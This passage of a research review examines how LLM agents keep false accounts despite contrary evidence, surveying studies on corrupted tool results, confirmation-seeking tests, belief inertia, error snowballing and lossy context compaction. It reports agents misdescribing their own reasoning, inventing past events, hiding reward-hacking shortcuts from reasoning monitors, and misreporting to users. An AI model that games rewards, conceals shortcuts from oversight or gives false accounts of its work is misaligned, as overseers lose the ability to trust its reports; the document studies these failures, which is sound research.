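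A transcript alone can sometimes show that an agent has misdescribed its own reasoning. In another run from Ríos-García and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. A tool gave it 20 possible structures, including the right one. The agent wrote that it was "Looking back at the isomers list" to focus on a particular type, then simulated methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate. That molecule has 16 carbon atoms instead of 18, so it can't have been a correct entry on the list the agent said it was using.

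Claudius's explanation fails a similar check, since Claudius can't have learned about a joke at a meeting that never happened. But the invented meeting may have affected what Claudius did next. Once it was in Claudius's notes, the story gave Claudius a reason to stop claiming to be human. An agent's false account of the past can therefore influence its later behaviour, because the agent may read it again.

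The best recent measurement of unfaithful reasoning here is in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The passage analyses a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to stop mentioning shortcuts without teaching it to stop taking them.

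The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests the pressure on its reasoning caused the change.

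If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% increase applies to all shortcuts, it took 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Shortcut-related words fell much more, probably because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. A monitor that counted those words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

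This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often Google's released models leave out their reasons. The starting figure is also somewhat reassuring, because the model mentioned nearly nine in ten shortcuts before the training. Leaving out a reason is different from inventing one, so the result is more relevant to the many agents that never mention contrary evidence than to the chemistry agent, which discussed it openly. It shows that when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the agent overlooked it, particularly if developers have trained the agent on what its reasoning contains.

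An agent's written doubts can also be accurate and have no effect on its decision. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) reviews research showing that models' stated confidence is related to whether they are correct. But models may still fail to use what they know about their own reliability when they choose an action. The paper compares this to a distinction in psychology between monitoring one's thinking and controlling it. The gym verifier fits this description well, because it correctly noted that the distances were simulated, but the note didn't change its report. The chemistry agent may have had the same problem and added its remark about simulation errors afterwards.

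Emotional language needs similar caution. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that, once it accepted the date, the model wrote to Karpathy, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now." People in stories often say such things when they discover they are in the wrong year, and language models learn from many stories. The quote doesn't establish that the model felt anything, or that discomfort made it resist the evidence.

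### What a few cases can establish

One well-documented run can prove that a behaviour is possible. The chemistry agent rejected a hypothesis for a good reason and submitted it two messages later. Opus 4.5 kept a contradicted account even though the account made its work look worse, so agents do not hold on only to flattering accounts.

These cases can't show how common such behavior is. Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 became news because it was funny, and a model that accepted the date would probably not have been reported. Ríos-García and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate particular failures, and Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

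Single cases are weak evidence about causes too. Claudius dropped its claim to be human after employees challenged it, it realized the date, and it invented a meeting. All three happened within a short time, and any one of them might have been enough. Opus 4.5 had read Sonnet 4.5's report before it misread the screen, so we can't tell whether it would have made the same mistake without the report.

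Researchers can roughly test what influenced an agent's interpretation by rerunning it from an earlier point, if they have the full record and the same model is still available. They can't do this with Dorothy Martin's followers to see how they would have acted on the night of 20 December 1954 without Riecken there. With Opus 4.5, they could restart it just before it checked Substack, a hundred times with Sonnet 4.5's report in its context and a hundred times without. If Opus declared a hallucination equally often in both versions, the confusing screen would be enough to explain the mistake. If it did so mainly after reading the report, then the report's false story had changed how it interpreted the screen.

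## Experiments that give agents a false story and then contradict it

Researchers can give an agent a false claim, let it work, and then let it find evidence against the claim, instead of waiting for an agent to go wrong and rerunning it. They then know when the false story began and which later results contradict it, whereas people labelling old transcripts have to infer both.

*Let It Go*, the paper that defines narrative lock-in, tries to do this directly, with experiments in eight task domains and four models. It describes its results as preliminary but concludes that the pattern is reproducible. If so, lock-in isn't limited to a few odd transcripts. But experiments that deliberately trigger lock-in don't measure how often agents fall into it unprovoked. Other experiments have tested smaller parts of the problem, and their findings on how agents handle a single false result are more encouraging.

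### One false result in a successful run

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* starts from runs in which an agent correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The researchers replaced one tool result that the answer relied on with one of six kinds of faulty result. Some were missing or irrelevant, and others were fluent but wrong. The agent then continued with tools that worked normally.

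Suppose an agent has to find out where the director of a certain film was born. It looks up the film, and the altered page names the wrong director. It then looks up that person and gets an unaltered page that doesn't mention the film, which gives it a reason to go back and check who directed it.

The study covered 3,175 altered runs with three models. Agents still gave the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In about 63% of those correct runs (54.8% of all judged runs), they never acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong.

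Recovery depended most on the model. GPT-4.1 recovered 94–98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 71–78%. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant results but usually missed fluent but false ones. If those ranges cover the different kinds of fault, as they seem to, each model recovered about as often from the faults agents usually missed as from those they often noticed, so noticing a fault may not have helped much.

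### What silent recovery can mean

An agent that recovers silently may have changed its mind without writing that it had. In the film example, the agent believed the altered page, found that the supposed director had no connection to the film, searched again and used the new name.

But the agent may never have believed the altered page. The model may have relied on what it learned in training about who directed the film, or the agent may have overlooked the page, as other agents overlook true results. Ríos-García and colleagues counted such neglect as a failure, but here it would have kept the agent from adopting a false belief. In either case the agent would have had no false belief to give up, so the 87.5% figure would overstate how often agents revised one.

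Memory could account for many of the correct answers. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on HotpotQA with a search tool that returned no evidence. The model's F1 score, which measures how closely the words of its answers match the correct ones, was 52.7 out of 100, compared with 65.8 when the tool worked. Starting from successful runs probably increases the share of answers that come from memory, because it favours questions that are easy for the model.

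Researchers could separate these explanations by copying the run just after the false result and asking the copy who directed the film. If the copy gives the false name and the original run later gives the right answer, the agent has probably revised a belief.

Even when the answer is right, silent recovery leaves the user unaware that a tool returned something false. The false page also stays in the agent's history and may end up in a later summary.

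### When the truth is harder to find

Zhang and colleagues also varied how long the false evidence lasted. They kept the agent's instructions and tools the same and changed only what the search tool returned. These are the HotpotQA scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

| What the search tool returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Honest results throughout | 44.8 |
| A wrong page first, then honest results | 39.1 |
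| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Related but wrong pages throughout | 9.5 |
| Shuffled, off-target paragraphs throughout | 4.7 |

One wrong page lowered the agent's score by about 6 points, while a constant supply of off-target text lowered it by 40. In a separate test in the same paper, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to this model, which is hard to reconcile with the 6-point drop. The kind of corruption may explain the difference.

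The agent trusted the tool too much, since it did worse with wrong pages than with no evidence at all. This isn't lock-in, because when every page is wrong, the agent never receives a correct result that would contradict its account. The low scores also may not reflect false beliefs. GPT-4o scored only 2.8 with shuffled results, but it used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have still been searching when its steps ran out.

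Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found much less recovery. They gave four agents tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced faults into 2,100 runs. Agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs. In 6–26%, they confidently gave a wrong answer, typically after accepting faulty data without retrying or flagging it.

A model can't remember the contents of a file that researchers created for a test, so these agents had fewer ways to find the truth. This may explain much of the gap between the two studies. An agent that accepts a false result without comment can still answer correctly if the truth is available elsewhere, but will probably answer incorrectly if it isn't.

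Some faults are also easier to notice than others. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. Some faults produced an error message, while others left the reply looking normal but changed its content, for example by shifting a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value.

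The second figure is less impressive given that the models also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. Some of those reports were justified, since the test environments produce errors of their own. An error message raised the rate by about 65 points over that baseline, while a wrong value raised it by only 32.

Most of the faults did little measurable harm to the outcome. Kraishan counted a recovery when the agent left the environment in the same state as it had in a run without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool lowered that rate to 39.9%, and no other fault clearly lowered it. The wrong values changed what the agent read but not the underlying records, so an agent could believe a false number and still complete the task correctly. Some of the wrong answers in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* may also come from ordinary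 variation between runs rather than from the false evidence.

### Why confirming tests can't expose a narrow rule

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what evidence the agent would see. An agent that chooses its own tests may never come across the evidence against its account.

The psychologist Peter Wason studied this problem in people in 1960. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal he told them whether it fitted. The rule was that each number had to be larger than the one before.

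Suppose a participant guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two".

| Test | Does it fit the guess? | Does it fit the rule? | What the participant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Nothing against the guess |
| 20-22-24 | Yes | Yes | Nothing against the guess |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | Nothing against the guess |
| 1-3-5 | No | Yes | The guess is wrong |

The participant could go on with 30-32-34 and 100-102-104 forever and hear "yes" every time. Let G be all the sets of three numbers that fit the guess, and R all those that fit the real rule. The guess is too narrow, so everything in G is also in R:

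G ⊂ R.

Any test from G therefore gets a "yes". Only a test in R but outside G, such as 1-3-5, can expose the mistake, and the participant has to expect a "no" when proposing it. Trying to disprove the guess doesn't always work. The 6-4-2 test fails because both the guess and the real rule exclude it.

Confirming tests can, however, expose a guess that is too broad, so choosing them isn't always a sign of poor reasoning. For example, if the real rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and the participant guesses "increasing numbers", then 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no".

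In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of this task. Each starting set of numbers fitted several plausible rules. For example, −1, −81 and −91 are all negative, end in 1 and are in descending order. If the hidden rule is "all negative" and the model guesses "negative numbers ending in 1", tests that fit the guess will never reveal the error. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 rounds, and in each round it stated a guess and then proposed a test.

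| Model | Games in which it found the rule | Tests that contradicted its guess, per 100 that fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 14 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 50% | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 73% | 66 |

All eleven models proposed more tests that fitted their guesses than tests that contradicted them. Before the researchers tried any remedies, the average success rate across all eleven was about 32%. The 42% in the paper's abstract is the average for the six models that reasoned before answering. Newer models have since replaced all eleven.

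Jhaveri and colleagues found that models with a higher share of contradicting tests tended to succeed more often. But turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models raised the success rate and lowered the share of contradicting tests at all three sizes. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses or making better use of the answers.

The pattern among Wason's participants was much stronger. Those whose first announced rule was correct had proposed an average of 179 contradicting tests per 100 confirming ones, compared with 24 for those who were wrong. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Wason's participants could announce a rule whenever they liked and learned whether it was right, while the models had to state a guess in every round and never received feedback on it.

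### Seeking evidence and recognising it

Jhaveri and colleagues measured how models select evidence, which is different from how they interpret it. Suppose a model guesses that the rule is "even numbers". If it proposes only sets of even numbers, it is looking for evidence that supports its guess. If it proposes 1-3-5, is told that the set fits, and still answers "even numbers", it has failed to use contrary evidence. A model could do badly at the task just by choosing poor tests, without ever ignoring or reinterpreting a result.

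An agent's record can therefore contain no contradicting evidence because the agent never ran a test that could have proved its account wrong. If someone gave it the result for 1-3-5, it might change its mind at once.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* measured both abilities. The agents studied simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agents could change gene activity, observe the effects, and then name the fault. Because the researchers had built the organisms, they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the real fault from a rival explanation.

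Agents chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, only slightly more often than the 19.2% expected from random selection. Even so, in 91% of the sessions where a rival could be ruled out, the agent ran at least one experiment that counted against a rival, typically with 16 experiments still to come. It named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions, so poor choice of experiments can't explain most of the failures.

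In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it three times. Each result fitted the real fault better than a fault in G008. Fourteen experiments later, the agent diagnosed a fault in G008. The researchers' other tests suggest a simpler explanation for this apparent lock-in.

When *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* showed models a single decisive result and told them what each explanation predicted, they gave up a contradicted hypothesis 94–100% of the time. When given the predictions, they also found the decisive result in a full log with 88–100% accuracy. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to 51–74%.

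An agent can't recognise evidence against its narrative unless it can work out what the narrative predicts. The agent that blamed G008 may not have known that a fault in G008 would have produced different results.

The study also roughly tests whether agents were attached to their own accounts. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced nearly all the logs. In its original investigations, it correctly diagnosed 58% of the organisms they covered, and it diagnosed the same share correctly when it read neutral versions of the logs afresh. If its earlier reasoning had been holding it back, it should have done better without that reasoning, so the scores give no sign that it was defending its original account. But they could hide gains on some organisms and losses on others, and the fresh reader had to answer in one short response.

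### Why agents recover here but rarely in failed runs

In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, agents recovered in 87.5% of the altered HotpotQA runs, yet Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents in failed runs usually did nothing about contrary evidence. The results are compatible, partly because the samples are very different. Failed runs exclude agents that recovered and succeeded, while the HotpotQA experiment began with questions that an agent had already answered correctly.

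*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 runs in which agents looked for the causes of faults in large online services. A detailed analysis of some of these runs found that successful agents tended to use the evidence they retrieved, while unsuccessful agents more often left decisive evidence unused.

An agent that recovers from most single errors can still fail often in long tasks. If an agent met five false results and had an independent 87.5% chance of recovering from each, it would recover from all five only 51% of the time.

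The tasks differ too. An agent answering a HotpotQA question can often reach the answer by another search or from memory, and a wasted search does little harm. The agent waiting for Alex Turner's reply had sent its question to the wrong person, and it could recover only by recognising its mistake and sending another message. The two studies also count different things. The HotpotQA study counts a correct final answer as a recovery even if the agent never responded to the contrary evidence.

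In the HotpotQA runs, the agent had also only just read the false story in one altered result and had not yet repeated it in a plan or 81 status reports. The tools then returned accurate, relevant evidence whenever the agent searched. In failed runs, by contrast, the contradicting evidence may be as weak as a colleague's silence.

Researchers could measure the effect of evidence strength separately. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes the Evidence Ladder, an experiment in which agents try to discover a physical law in a simulated universe. The law stays the same at every level, but the observations distinguish it more clearly from a familiar but wrong alternative at each new level. Each of 40 trials uses a new agent, so no agent carries a conclusion from one level to the next. If stronger evidence helps agents abandon a familiar idea, they should find the real law more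 often at each level.

### What a decisive test of lock-in needs

None of these experiments separates lock-in from all the other reasons an agent might keep a false account. Suppose an agent is investigating why an online shop's checkout is slow. The researchers give it a false log that leads it to blame the database. It later receives accurate timings showing that the database responds in five milliseconds while the payment service takes four seconds.

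A fresh agent should see the same evidence without the original agent's conclusions. It must see the false log as well as the honest timings, or it will do better simply because nobody misled it. The effect of the agent's own account is then

P(blames the database | evidence and own account) − P(blames the database | evidence alone).

If the original agent blames the database 60% of the time and the fresh agent 55%, the evidence is mostly just hard to interpret. If the fresh agent does so only 10% of the time, the account is probably affecting how the original agent reads the timings.

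*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared agents judging their own work with a separate judge, in a task where the transcript showed whether the work had succeeded. The agents mistook a lack of progress for progress half the time, while the separate judge never did. But each version had only three repetitions, and the researchers had improved the judge during the study, so the difference may not be due only to agents judging their own work.

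Researchers should also test whether it matters who made the claim. They could use the same sentence, "the database is causing the delay", in every run and label it as the agent's own conclusion in some runs and a teammate's in others. An agent might defend its own conclusion more strongly, or it might trust a teammate more, as Opus 4.5 did when it accepted Sonnet 4.5's mistaken report.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) uses a similar design to study false accusations. Some tasks start with correct work that the setup attributes to the agent's earlier self or to a teammate. In others, the agent does the work itself before someone wrongly calls the work faulty. Including both kinds is a good idea, because an agent that has only been told it wrote something doesn't have the reasoning behind that work in its context.

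The contradiction should arrive early in some runs and late in others. After two steps, the agent only suspects the database, but after 30 it may have rewritten several queries and recorded the diagnosis in its notes. If lock-in grows as the agent builds on its story, the late contradiction should have less effect. But a late contradiction also arrives in a longer context, which can make a model less accurate, so a fair comparison would include runs with 30 steps of unrelated work before the timings arrive. Existing studies provide little evidence about late contradictions. The faults in Kraishan's study typically occurred around the third step, and the false page in Zhang and colleagues' recovery test was the first search result.

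In some runs, the original story must be true and the evidence against it wrong. For example, the database is slow, but a faulty monitor reports normal timings. Without such runs, an agent that abandons every claim at the first objection would get a perfect score. A good agent would keep its story much more often when it is true than when it is false. An agent that keeps true stories 95% of the time and false ones 90% of the time is stubborn, and one that keeps them 10% and 5% of the time gives in too easily.

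In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents recorded their confidence in each hypothesis and updated it as evidence arrived. No hypothesis that began with a confidence above 0.7 was later reversed, which may be because the agents were stubborn or because those hypotheses were right. Some evidence suggests that models also give up hypotheses too easily. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, models abandoned their hypothesis in 5 to 13 of 43 cases where the result was too close to call.

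*AGM-Bench* tests models against AGM theory's formal rules for rational belief change. The theory is a branch of logic that covers what a reasoner should accept and what it should keep. One rule, Success, requires the reasoner to accept new information. That standard works if the information is reliable, but it would be wrong for an agent reading a faulty monitor.

Researchers need separate scores for what the agent believes, what it does and what it tells the user. To measure belief, they can ask a copy of the agent which component is slow, so that the question doesn't alert the agent doing the work. To measure action, they can check which component the original agent tries to repair. An agent's actions may not match its beliefs. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stopped searching when they had judged the results useless.

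A successful outcome is also not enough to judge an agent's actions. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* made lookups fail in simulated airline bookings and found that agents could complete the task while also changing records without supporting evidence. In the checkout example, an agent might restart every component, including the payment service, and fix the delay while still believing that the database had caused it.

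The agent's report needs the most careful scoring, because expressions of doubt can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that when their small Qwen model hedged more in its first step, it was more likely to fail. Reinterpretation is even harder to identify. Kraishan first used a language model to label whether agents acknowledged a problem or noticed it and explained it away, but the model's agreement with a human labeller was only 0.47 (Cohen's kappa). In most of the disagreements, the human labelled the problem as acknowledged and the model labelled it as explained away. Kraishan then dropped the distinction and counted only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, which raised the kappa to 0.69. A test of lock-in needs the distinction, so its designers will have to decide in advance which explanations would be reasonable. For example, an agent that blames the monitor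 might be right, but it should at least check a second monitor.

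## Why a contradicted belief persists inside an agent

A transcript can show that an agent kept its account after evidence contradicted it, but it seldom shows why. Four causes are plausible, and experiments support some of them much better than others.

| Possible cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent expects its action to have worked | Measured in small agents in a simulated household |
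| Mistakes in earlier text make later mistakes likelier | Measured several times, mostly in question answering and arithmetic |
| A summary keeps a conclusion and drops the grounds for it | Measured in one coding session and in constructed memory tasks |
| Training rewards finished, coherent work | Mostly conjecture |

None of these causes requires the agent to want its account to be true.

### A belief that forms before the result arrives

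Wang and colleagues studied agents in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, and measured what the agents believed just before and just after a result that they went on to ignore. The belief score starts with the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The researchers then subtract the model's general leaning toward "yes" or "no" and, if the true answer is "no", reverse the sign, so that a positive value means a correct belief.

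Suppose an agent opens a cabinet expecting to find a mug, but the cabinet is empty. If we ask the model "Is there a mug in the cabinet?" with no history, it gives "yes" a score of 1.0 and "no" a score of 0.6, so it favors "yes" by 0.4.

| Moment | "Yes" | "No" | Raw belief | Minus the leaning | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening the cabinet | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| After opening it, before the result | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
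| After reading that it is empty | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |

In the last row, the model is still about nine times as likely to answer "yes" as "no".

These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the pattern in the 100 cases of neglect that Wang and colleagues examined, where the result of the action corrected the agents' wrong beliefs only slightly. The only new text between the first two measurements was the agent's own thought and action, so the false belief came from the agent and not from anything misleading in the household. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents hold on to what they expected the action to achieve.

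The researchers chose these cases because the agent's next reasoning step had ignored the result, which limits what the last measurement can show. In a separate check, the probe agreed with the agent's next thought 96% of the time when that thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". So when an agent's reasoning ignored the result, the probe was almost certain to detect the false belief. The earlier measurements are more informative because they show when the false belief appeared. But the sample excludes agents that formed an equally wrong expectation and then corrected it, so it can't show how often agents keep a wrong expectation after seeing a result that contradicts it.

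Wang and colleagues then added a plain description of the true state to the end of the history. The agents' beliefs became correct and their success rate rose markedly, so many of them could complete the rest of the task once they had the facts right. This doesn't explain why they had missed the facts, because a sentence such as "the cabinet is empty and there is no mug in it" comes last in the history, answers the question almost word for word, and may include more than the original observation did. The researchers' remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write out its expectation and compare it with the result.

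When the agents' history was cut to the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia, so the main problem wasn't that the observation got lost in a long history. The shortened history presumably still included the agent's latest thought and action. Deleting the thought while keeping the action would help show whether the expectation written in it caused the inertia.

The models trained for the study had only 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have used this probe on the far larger models behind today's leading agents, and outsiders usually can't, because it needs access to the model's logits.

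### How earlier mistakes lead to later ones

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, including its own. Once a false statement is in the context, a continuation that agrees with it may be more likely than one that retracts it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this "hallucination snowballing". The paper tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. More than 95% of the time, both models gave their answer in the first word, before working through the question, and then explained it.

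GPT-4 said that 10,733 was not prime because it was 3 × 3,577. (That product is 10,731.) When asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly said no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could often identify the false claims but made them anyway, apparently to fit the answers they had already given.

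Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced the errors. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures still contained a snowballed claim, because an early mistake in the reasoning could lead to later ones. Today's leading models usually reason before they answer, so they mostly avoid committing to an answer in the first word and then justifying it. An agent can still build on an early mistake over many steps, since a mistaken thought at step 5 may remain in its context at step 50.

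*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this with a task in which models received a list of words, each with a number, and kept a running total as the researchers named one word per turn. The researchers made a chosen share of the earlier totals in the history wrong. They judged each addition separately, so a model that correctly added 7 to a wrong total still got credit for that turn. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected.

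Models may also repeat the particular mistake they see. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the context of seven open-weight models. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices then matched one of the planted answers. With four options and one planted mistake, about a third would match by chance, and more planted mistakes would raise that share. The researchers picked the planted answers at random, so the models' earlier preferences can't explain the result. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

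Larger models make fewer mistakes, but each mistake may increase the chance of another by a larger factor. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long factual answers from open models. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make a false claim after a false claim as after a true one, and the largest was 1.71 times as likely. The largest model was still more accurate in both cases. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. Multiplying by those ratios gives roughly 50% and 80% after a false claim. The paper's description of larger models as less reliable is therefore misleading.

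### Does reasoning solve the problem?

Reasoning fully solved the problem in the running-total task, but results from other studies are more mixed. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), on tasks with step-by-step calculation, models that think before answering recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper describes as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often.

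It may matter whether the mistake is in an earlier answer or in the reasoning itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted irrelevant or misleading thoughts into models' reasoning. Large models could identify such thoughts almost perfectly when asked to judge them, but struggled to recover when the thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures examined, the model reconsidered at least once, but it rechecked details within the same line of thought and never noticed that it was answering the wrong question. An agent investigating a slow checkout could similarly keep rechecking its database query without asking whether the database is the problem.

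A long context can also weaken checking. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context made two reasoning models check their own work less often. Inserting "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of the models' reasoning on mathematics problems improved accuracy, but it helped less when the model had the extra context, even though the reasoning it had to check was the same. The study did not use agent tasks, but agents routinely work with long histories, so their self-checks may also become less effective late in a run.

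### Models also abandon answers they should keep

Park and colleagues found that models often give up a justified answer when someone withdraws part of the evidence for it, even though the whole conversation remains in context. This would be rare if earlier text simply kept models from changing their answers.

The candidate-selection task was one of four. In another, adapted from the bAbI tests, models had to say where a person was after a series of movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, they had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of statements. These are the average scores when models answered without explaining themselves.

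| Task | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Locating a person (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% |

In three of the four tasks, the models' main error was therefore the reverse of belief inertia. Some models may have been using a shortcut in the two logic tasks, where the correct new answer was always "Unknown". A model that said "Unknown" after every withdrawal would get every changed answer right and every unchanged answer wrong. The models' written explanations in the candidate task show a similar shortcut. Two Gemma models treated a candidate who had just lost priority as having left the contest, so they chose a candidate with 774 points as the highest scorer, although the one who had lost priority had 837.

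Questions about a person's location produced more of the opposite error. If the researchers tell the models that Mary went to the kitchen and then the garden, and later withdraw the report about the garden, the correct answer changes back to the kitchen. The models' accuracy in such cases was only 56.4%, though it was only 76.1% on the original questions.

The models behind these averages differed widely. In the candidate task, Qwen3-32B kept a justified answer 97.8% of the time and OLMo-3-7B only 0.2%, so the 46.7% average is a poor predictor of how a particular model will behave.

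Park and colleagues also tested whether models were relying on their own earlier answers. Models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention from the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply, to either the original evidence or the model's previous answer. If models kept an outdated answer because they were attending to it, blocking that attention should have made them more likely to change it.

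In the bAbI cases where the answer should have changed, hiding the earlier answer lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. In the same kind of case in the other three tasks, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Hiding the evidence lowered bAbI accuracy by 25.1 points, which is less surprising because the models needed the movement reports.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a visible earlier answer hurts models' performance, because information from that answer could still reach the model through other positions in the prompt. The blocked and unblocked runs also used different software and separately generated conversations, so the researchers call the comparison descriptive, not causal. When they repeated the test with matched conversations and blocked several positions at a time, hiding the earlier answer still didn't help, and accuracy on the same bAbI cases fell by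 6.9 points.

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, conjecture that a model handles many similar cases with one shared internal state, so correcting some cases disturbs others. This might explain why models revise too much. In their tests with number rules, models changed answers that should have stayed the same, but the researchers did not locate such a state inside a model.

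Withdrawing evidence is different from contradicting a belief, and a one-word answer is very different from a diagnosis that an agent has spent 30 steps acting on. The study does show that models don't always stick to what they have written. Whether a model keeps or revises its position depends on the task, the model and how the new information is worded.

### When a summary keeps the conclusion and loses the reasons

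Compaction can make a belief persist by removing the evidence against it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes something close to this in a real coding session. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B was asked to find out why text copied from a terminal program contained stray spaces and line breaks, and to fix it. The agent worked out how to intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so, but compaction replaced its history before it had written the code. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user, "The mouse-selection copy has no hook".

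The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction and changed only how the scaffold shortened the history.

| Treatment of the history | Runs in which the agent kept its approach |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Default summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| Automatic digest of the recent history | 12 of 35 |
| Record keeping all the agent's visible messages, with a search tool | 24 of 35 |

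This is good evidence that compaction caused the change in that session. The runs without compaction needed a slightly different model setup to fit the longer history, but the message-keeping method preserved the approach in 7 of 10 runs on that setup, about its usual rate. Most of the agents that lost the approach came to believe it was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki designed the message-keeping method themselves, though they registered their predictions in advance.

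A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, did even worse with the default summary. It kept the approach in none of 20 runs, compared with 14 of 20 when it had the record of visible messages. All 20 summaries described the session as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function, although the plan was unfinished.

The study covers a single session, which was unusually vulnerable because the agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, and the default summarizer doesn't receive that reasoning. The false belief also wasn't permanent, since the agent found the hook again in the original session after the user objected.

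Common instructions for summaries may encourage this kind of loss. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt from Codex CLI, which calls for progress, key decisions, important context, next steps and any critical data needed to continue. The prompt doesn't specifically call for the evidence for or against each decision. The next model is then told that another language model started the work, and instructed to build on it and "avoid duplicating work". That is sensible advice for saving time, but it could discourage an agent from rechecking a diagnosis. Nobody appears to have tested whether the wording has this effect.

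Summaries and memory files can also remove doubt. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes into 25 words. When a note's uncertainty appeared as an aside, such as "(unconfirmed)", the compressed version kept the claim with its doubt 21% of the time, stated it as plain fact 28% of the time, and otherwise dropped it. More than half of the surviving claims had therefore lost their doubt. Few real summaries are this short, so the usual rate is probably lower.

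A change of wording like this can affect what an agent does. In Kwon (2026), *Manufactured Confidence*, an agent decided whether to grant requests from an employee named Alice. When its memory contained the false, unhedged statement that Alice was an administrator, each of the five models tested granted unauthorized access in 81% of requests. When the statement was that she was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models never granted it, and the other three granted it in 24–40% of requests.

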